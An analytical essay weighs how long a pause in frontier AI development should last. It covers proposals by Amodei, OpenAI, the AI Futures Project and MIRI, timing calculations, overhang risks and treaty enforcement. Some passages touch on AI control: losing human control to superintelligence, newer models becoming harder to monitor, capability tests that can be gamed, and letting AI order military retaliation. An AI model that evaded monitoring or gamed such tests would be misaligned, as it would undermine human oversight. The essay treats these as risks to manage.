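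The details of a waiting period affect how much safety work it allows. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a wait of 10 days at first, possibly increasing to 90. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, such as when the developer needed a new model to stop a harmful one. The developer could continue training during the wait. Blocking training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

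Gan's comparison of ways to slow AI development includes stricter limits suggested by the AI Futures Project. One would allow companies to do AI research only with models at least nine months old. Another would require them to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In Gan's example, a company at full speed uses half its computing power for that purpose.

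Häggström considers Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to about 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. The comparison is fair if developers can't tell how close they are to a dangerous model, but the case for stopping also depends on what they could learn during a pause.

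### Who sets the limit, and by what test

Some opponents object to Amodei's part in designing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests.

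Both objections are reasons to give outsiders control over the rules, which Amodei's plan partly does through a government agency and independent evaluators. They don't show that the waiting period is too long or too short. A rule could benefit Anthropic and still reduce the risk to everyone else.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disagrees with Amodei about the risk. He complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that competent and moderately cautious companies can make the risk very small. If Amodei is right, a delay of months may be enough, but better management won't solve a problem that requires new science.

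On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their plan could therefore lead to a series of short pauses or a permanent one.

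They suggested deciding when a model has reached a limit by measuring how well it predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could therefore exceed a limit without appearing to.

The length of such a pause depends mostly on what counts as adequate. In the earlier example, where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people alive today comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is still 18.6%. Few regulators would accept a risk that high. If they required it to fall to 1%, the wait would be 37 years. That is almost the same as the best delay on the impersonal view, so a strict safety standard can delay launch about as long as giving great weight to future people.

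### Months or years of a lead

A leading company or country can also pause by itself until competitors catch up, as in Greenblatt's Plans B and C. That may give it far less time than it would like.

The timing formula shows when a short pause would be best even without competitors. The table gives the starting risk at which each delay is best for people alive today, at Bostrom's death rate and without discounting. "None" means the delay is too long even if the starting risk is 100%.

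| Best delay | 2% of risk removed each year | 10% removed each year | 50% removed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 54.0% | 19.1% | 4.0% |
| 1 year | 54.8% | 20.7% | 6.8% |
| 3 years | 57.1% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| 10 years | 65.8% | 53.4% | None |
| 30 years | 98.5% | None | None |

If research removes 10% of the risk each year, a pause of two to nine months is best only if the starting risk is between about 19% and 20%. If research reduces risk much faster, a pause of months is best only if the launch is already fairly safe. For example, if research halves the risk every year, a three-month pause is best when the starting risk is 4%.

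A pause of months can also be best if safety progress comes in a brief early burst. On Bostrom's schedule, a pause of exactly 3.6 months, the length of the burst, is best if the risk starts between about 3% and 11%. If research slows to 2% a year as soon as the burst ends, the same pause is best for any starting risk between about 3% and 77%. At the top of that range, a launch after the pause would still have a 54% chance of killing everyone.

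How long a leading country could wait depends on how much its rivals rely on its work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks catching up would take about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez and Cox, says catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies slows Chinese ones too.

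*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also gives a lone leader about 12 months before a rival overtakes it. This adds no independent evidence, because the model is set up so that a rival starting six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

Greenblatt's Plan B allows a pause of up to three years, so the US government might have to slow its rivals as well as its own companies. On Bostrom's schedule, if research removes 10% of the risk a year in the moderate stage, a pause of up to three years is best when the risk is between about 14% and 43% at the time AGI becomes available. For most of that range, from 15% to 36%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast stage ends.

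Amodei's view that an "extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk implies more optimism about research. If research removed 80% of the remaining risk each year, a pause of one to two years would be best for starting risks between about 7% and 37%. Scher and colleagues cite his earlier estimates of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, which fall within that range, although such a catastrophe could leave survivors. But Gould and Bostock's results suggest that his 60-day waiting period would provide only about a third of a year of extra time.

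### A decade in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay than Amodei does. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He wants companies to pause capabilities research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume the research as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

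*AI 2040: Plan A* describes what could happen if the negotiations succeeded. The AI Futures Project recommends a ten-year delay during which some AI development would continue. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan, both countries would together raise a limit on AI capability, starting in the early 2030s. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would continue to train models and sell access to them, but only in data centers that both countries can inspect.

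The main pause begins in the mid-2030s and holds AI at the level of top human experts. If the AI systems doing alignment research then succeed, people give aligned AI control over matters such as nuclear weapons in about 2040, while human governments still make everyday policy. Superintelligence follows only once there is a reliable plan for aligning it too.

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and checks what the other is doing. The scenario puts the probability of something like this happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

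With steady progress of 10% a year, the best delay under the timing formula is ten years if the launch risk starts at about 53%. At any steady rate of progress, the starting risk must be at least about 51% for a ten-year delay to be best. With the more realistic death rate, both figures fall to about 25%.

The AI Futures Project's own estimates imply a best delay close to a decade. If ten years of delay lowered the chance of losing control of AI from the 75% the project expects at full speed to Kokotajlo's 15%, research would have removed about 15% of the remaining risk each year. The best delay for people alive today would then be 10.9 years at Bostrom's death rate, or about 15 years at the more realistic one.

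This calculation is a rough check. The two estimates may refer to different catastrophes, and the 15% reflects everything that could go wrong under the plan. People would also lose less during these ten years than Bostrom's formula assumes, because expert-level AI might already cure many diseases.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the project chose a decade mainly because the agreement might collapse, a secret project might catch up, and better chips and algorithms might make cheating easier. Someone more confident in the agreement could therefore accept the same estimates of AI risk and favor a longer delay.

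### A halt that could last decades

Under the MIRI agreement, the halt would begin before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

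The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council that other countries could join. Members would use sanctions and export controls against countries that refused to cooperate, and could eventually take stronger measures to disrupt a project aimed at superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI, and companies could still develop safe, specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

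A halt this long also requires limits on research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year such research cuts the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third. If this continued for ten years, matching a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 59,000 times fewer. An initially strict limit on computing power would then allow much more dangerous models. Limits on research matter less during a six-month pause, because the same trend would reduce the computing power needed by only about 40%.

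The halt would end when leaders judged that development could safely resume. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, including a strong record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, and protection against misuse. Leaders could also insist on first solving problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. Each additional condition could prolong the halt even after the risk of extinction had fallen.

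In October 2025, a public statement also set conditions instead of a date. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. Requiring public support could prolong a ban even if scientists solved alignment, because people might not want superintelligence at all.

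Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They want preparations for a much longer pause because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could still end the pause early. This is a good argument for keeping the option of a long pause, but it doesn't show that a pause of several decades would be best.

If safety progress is steady, a thirty-year delay is best for people alive today only if catastrophe is nearly certain at the start. At Bostrom's death rate, the starting risk must be at least about 94%, and research must remove no more than about 2.2% of the remaining risk each year. If research removes 2% a year, the starting risk must be 98.5%. The more realistic death rate lowers the minimum starting risk only to about 91%, because after thirty years that rate has nearly reached Bostrom's.

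A halt of decades is therefore consistent with the views of Yudkowsky and Soares. It could also be best if safety research started very slowly, or if one gives weight to future generations.

Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because societies take strict precautions against much smaller dangers, such as nuclear accidents. But the timing formula doesn't support decades of delay at a 10% risk. For any steady rate of safety progress, the best delay for people alive today is at most about 1.6 years at Bostrom's death rate, and less than five years at the more realistic one. Justifying a longer delay at that risk requires another reason, such as concern for future people or the belief that nobody has the right to impose such a risk.

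The AI Futures Project treats a longer halt, which it calls Plan S, as a serious alternative to its own plan. In the discussion under its announcement of *AI 2040*, supporters of Plan S hoped to gain more than 25 years. One also proposed severely limiting the supply of computing power while research on algorithms continued, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

It is harder to say what people would do with the extra decades. One commenter wanted to use them to make people more intelligent, so that a wiser population could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. A Plan A author replied that a large increase in intelligence across the whole population was very unlikely even in 60 years. About four-fifths of the people alive today would die in that time.

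## Whether a short pause can be kept short and useful

The calculations so far assume that somebody can choose the launch date and hold everyone to it, but nobody has that control. A government or company that starts a pause only changes the odds of what happens next, so it has to compare launching now with all the ways the pause might turn out.

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or just a campaign for one, could do harm. Some would make the pause remove less risk, some would make waiting more harmful, and some would leave no one in control of the pause's length. The table applies them to the earlier staged example, in which AGI is available today, the launch risk is 50% and the best pause for people alive today is 1.3 years. The table's 60% risk and doubled death rate are invented.

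| What happens | Launch risk | Average years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate launch | 50% | 700 |
| The pause works as planned | 17.4% | 1,120 |
| Research achieves nothing | 50% | 679 |
| A less careful developer launches instead | 60% | 543 |
| The pause works, but the death rate doubles during it | 17.4% | 1,085 |
| The pause collapses after 0.3 years | 34.8% | 906 |
| The pause never ends | None | 40 |

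A pause that came too early could achieve nothing because researchers would have little to study, and people might then refuse a later pause that would help. Badly written rules could also lead companies to fill in forms instead of reducing risk. But a useless pause shortens average life by only 21 years, while a successful one adds 420. If those were the only two outcomes, a 5% chance of success would be enough to make a pause worth trying.

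A pause is much worse if development moves to secret projects, less cooperative states or military programmes exempt from the rules. If a failed pause leads to a launch at 60% risk, the pause needs at least a 27% chance of working.

Greater harms from a pause matter less when the pause is short. Bostrom worries that a pause could cause a recession and make people fight over what they see as a fixed stock of resources. It would also prolong the danger from existing AI and from threats that better AI could help prevent. Yet even a doubled death rate would cancel only 36 of the 420 years gained.

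A pause that collapses early still yields about half the gain, because the most productive research comes first. If research started slowly instead, an early collapse could make the pause worse than no pause at all.

A campaign for a pause could cause some of the harms on Bostrom's list even if no pause follows. It could intensify competition between states, radicalise some supporters, or lead AI companies to band together and play down the risk. It could also discredit people who warned of a disaster that didn't come, though this harm has not been obvious since 2023. The laboratories ignored that year's open letter and no catastrophe followed, but by 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies were asking for help to slow development.

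### Why progress can jump after a pause

An overhang is hardware or algorithms that accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Suppose a government bans large training runs but lets companies keep buying chips. During the ban, factories produce more and better chips, and researchers find more efficient ways to train models. When the ban ends, companies can combine these advances to train a model far more capable than any that researchers have studied.

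That model might be no more capable than the one companies would have had by then without a pause. The danger is that companies skip the models in between, where researchers would have found new problems while the stakes were lower.

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, expected the computing power a dollar buys to keep doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold over a ten-year pause and 256-fold over twenty years, but only about 1.4-fold over 1.3 years.

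However, companies are also spending more. According to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing power is quadrupling each year. At that rate, it would be about six times as high after 1.3 years. Even a short pause could therefore create a large overhang, unless companies bought fewer chips because they couldn't use them to train bigger models.

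The more researchers achieve during the pause, the more risk the jump would have to add to cancel the benefit. In the staged example, the pause would be worse than an immediate launch only if the overhang raised the launch risk from 17.4% to more than 48%. If research in a one-year pause cut the risk by only 10%, from 50% to 45%, an overhang that added four percentage points would be enough to make the pause worse.

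Long pauses can create much larger overhangs. *AI 2040: Plan A* would restrict software progress from about 2030 while computing power kept growing. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth could take less than a day.

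A commenter on the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that a week-long experiment still takes a week, however many chips a company has. This makes "less than a day" hard to believe, but even an explosion lasting a few weeks would leave little time to correct mistakes. Safety research might speed up much less than the explosion. If Gan's illustrative returns held for a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power, safety research would go about 20 times faster and the explosion 600 times faster.

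A limit on training doesn't prevent an overhang if companies can keep buying chips. A limit on making chips prevents hardware from piling up, but algorithms can still improve. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, after 1.3 years a developer would need only about a quarter as much computing power to reach the same capability. To prevent both kinds of overhang, governments would have to restrict chips and research together. Alternatively, they could lift the limits gradually, so that researchers could study each new level of capability before developers reached the next.

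Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting capability rise slowly through better software. Governments could allow more chips later, but they would find it very hard to dismantle data centres already built. But large models reasoning in readable text are probably safer than small models reasoning in a form people can't read, and secret projects could steal algorithms more easily than chips. He is unsure which approach is safer overall.

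### The case that pauses backfire

Besides the overhang problem, Belrose argued that a pause would damage alignment research, which relies on trying a method, seeing how a model behaves and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have confined researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she considered already well aligned.

Belrose expected any realistic pause to leave out important countries. The least cautious researchers would move to laboratories in those countries or work for them remotely. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily to overtake those inside it. As they caught up, growing pressure to lift the restrictions all at once would make a gradual end unlikely, even though the overhang would make one necessary. She opposed even a successful global pause, because she thought the institutions enforcing it would make permanent tyranny too likely.

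Her critics replied that serious advocates wanted national limits as a step towards an international agreement, not a brief pause in a few countries. They pointed out that governments had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship, and had banned CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, although industry relied on them. These precedents show that international limits can work, but neither is a close match for AI, because the nuclear powers kept their own weapons and industry could replace CFCs with other chemicals.

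Since no government has imposed a general pause on frontier AI, most of Belrose's predictions remain untested. Her objection to pausing in 2023 has held up well, and Amodei now similarly argues that researchers could have learned little from the models of that time. Her optimism about alignment has held up less well, since alignment training often generalizes poorly and some new models are harder to monitor. She also expected progress to stay gradual without a pause, but companies now use AI to help build its successors, which could make progress sudden.

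Her argument about research is much weaker against a pause that begins once researchers have AGI to study. Her warnings about foreign competition and about a pause ending abruptly apply equally to early and late pauses.

### Why a long agreement becomes more dangerous

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that even an agreement between the United States and China should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because arms control agreements break down. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 94% chance of lasting 1.3 years, a 60% chance of lasting ten and a 21% chance of lasting thirty.

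Some chips might also stay hidden. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of all chips, because large data centres are hard to conceal and manufacturers keep records of their customers. A government could use the other 1.5% to build dangerous AI in secret. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the agreement. Alexander reports that the project would probably need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage.

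In its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project would stay hidden and win, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A commenter disagreed, arguing that China would benefit from slower American progress even if its secret project failed. This is a good reason to expect some cheating, especially if a government expects a mild penalty if caught.

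Hardware gets cheaper each year, which makes a pause harder to enforce. Once a university's computing cluster can train dangerous AI, inspectors would have to search for a few scattered computers instead of data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Alexander thinks stopping hardware progress entirely could require authoritarian controls or a general economic slowdown.

These problems compound one another, so the harm from delay rises faster over time. The expected harm from a collapse of the agreement in any year is the chance of collapse multiplied by the damage it would cause. Cheaper hardware and secret research raise the chance, while a growing overhang raises the damage. If the yearly chance of collapse doubles from 3% to 6%, and the extra extinction risk from a collapse doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points, the expected harm quadruples from 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points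 a year.

Meanwhile, research removes less risk as the pause goes on. In the staged example, it removes about 1.7 points between years 1.3 and 2.3, but only 0.2 points between years 6.3 and 7.3. An agreement that is worth keeping at first can therefore become too dangerous to prolong, even without counting the people who die waiting.

*AI 2040* proposes deterring cheating by placing each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China retaliated, both would lose most of their computing power. But each country would keep some chips in reserve, and because the American reserve would be larger, China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the United States from rebuilding, which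 would wreck most of the American physical economy.

A few days of hesitation could let the cheater win. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the attack automatically. The agreement would then depend on trustworthy AI, which the pause is supposed to give researchers time to build.

### A company, a country or an international agreement

A leading company that pauses alone has very little time before rivals catch up. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead lasted just over three months. These figures cover only models with published scores, so a company with a stronger unreleased model could have more time. In the staged example, a three-month pause would lower the launch risk from 50% to 37% and provide about 42% of the possible gain.

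A national moratorium could last longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that tests AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might reach nine months. In the staged example, a seven-month pause would lower the risk to 29% and provide about 68% of the possible gain.

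Competition comes from open-weight models as well as from China. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A government can stop its companies from training larger models, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. China also has many developers who could catch up. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

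An international agreement could provide years of delay, but it would be harder to reach and harder to end on time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that neither the American nor the Chinese government has an institution with both the technical skill and the security authority needed for a serious dialogue on AI safety. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that the two countries would disagree about who keeps the lead. Washington would find it hard to accept terms that helped China catch up, and China would see terms that preserved the American lead as containment.

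The next table compares the three kinds of pause. The pause lengths for a company and a country are based on recent leads, and the chances are rough judgments.

| Who pauses | Likely length | Chance of ending on time | Chance of ending too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company | About 3 months | High, because competitors will catch up | High, because they may catch up before the research is done |
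| One country | 4 to 14 months | Medium, because a law can outlast its purpose | Medium to high, because foreign progress creates pressure to resume |
| The United States and China together | Several years | Low, because no competitor forces an end | Low at first, but rising each year |

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement body and competitors would end it. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long if it grows out of a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. An international agreement would invite cheating unless strictly enforced, but strict enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. As a more limited option, he suggests that the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data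 centres are idle.

### If a short pause becomes permanent

A pause could become permanent without anyone planning it. Bostrom compares the launch to jumping into cold water, where a swimmer who has decided to go in keeps putting it off for another minute. Leaders might likewise find a reason to wait each time the launch date arrived. The same could happen if those in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, since new leaders with the same preference would have replaced them by then. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not if one developer or an international body controls the date.

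A simple calculation shows how much this possibility matters to people alive today. In the staged example, launching now gives them an average of 700 more years of life, a successful 1.3-year pause gives them 1,120, and a permanent ban gives them 40. If the chance of a permanent ban is b, a pause gives an average of (1 − b) × 1,120 + b × 40. This equals 700 when b is 420/1,080, or about 39%. The same calculation for other starting risks gives:

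| Launch risk today | Average years if launched now | Average years after a 1.3-year pause | Chance of a permanent ban that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,330 | 1,333 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 1,120 | 1,262 | 12% |
| 50% | 700 | 1,120 | 39% |
| 80% | 280 | 979 | 74% |

People who disagree about the danger of AI will therefore disagree even more about the danger of a permanent ban. At a 5% starting risk, a one-in-500 chance of a permanent ban is enough to cancel the benefit of the pause. The pause is still worthwhile at an 80% starting risk, even if a permanent ban is more likely than not.

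A fifty-year ban is very different from a permanent one. It would leave people alive today with an average of about 413 years of life, so a 1.3-year pause would be worthwhile even if it had a 59% chance of turning into a fifty-year ban. On the impersonal view, the fifty-year ban would be better than the short pause, because it would give humanity a 91% chance of survival instead of 82%, assuming an existential risk of 0.1% a year from other sources. A permanent ban would be nearly as bad as extinction on that view if humanity needs superintelligence to survive for long.

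An expiry date makes a permanent ban less likely, since supporters of the pause would have to win a new decision to extend it. But it also makes the pause more likely to end while the system is still very dangerous. In the staged example, compared with a pause that worked, people alive today would lose 441 years if the pause expired after 1.3 years having achieved nothing, and 1,080 years if it became permanent. At the example's starting risk, an automatic expiry is therefore worth having if it prevents a permanent ban at least two-fifths as often as it ends a pause before the research has worked.
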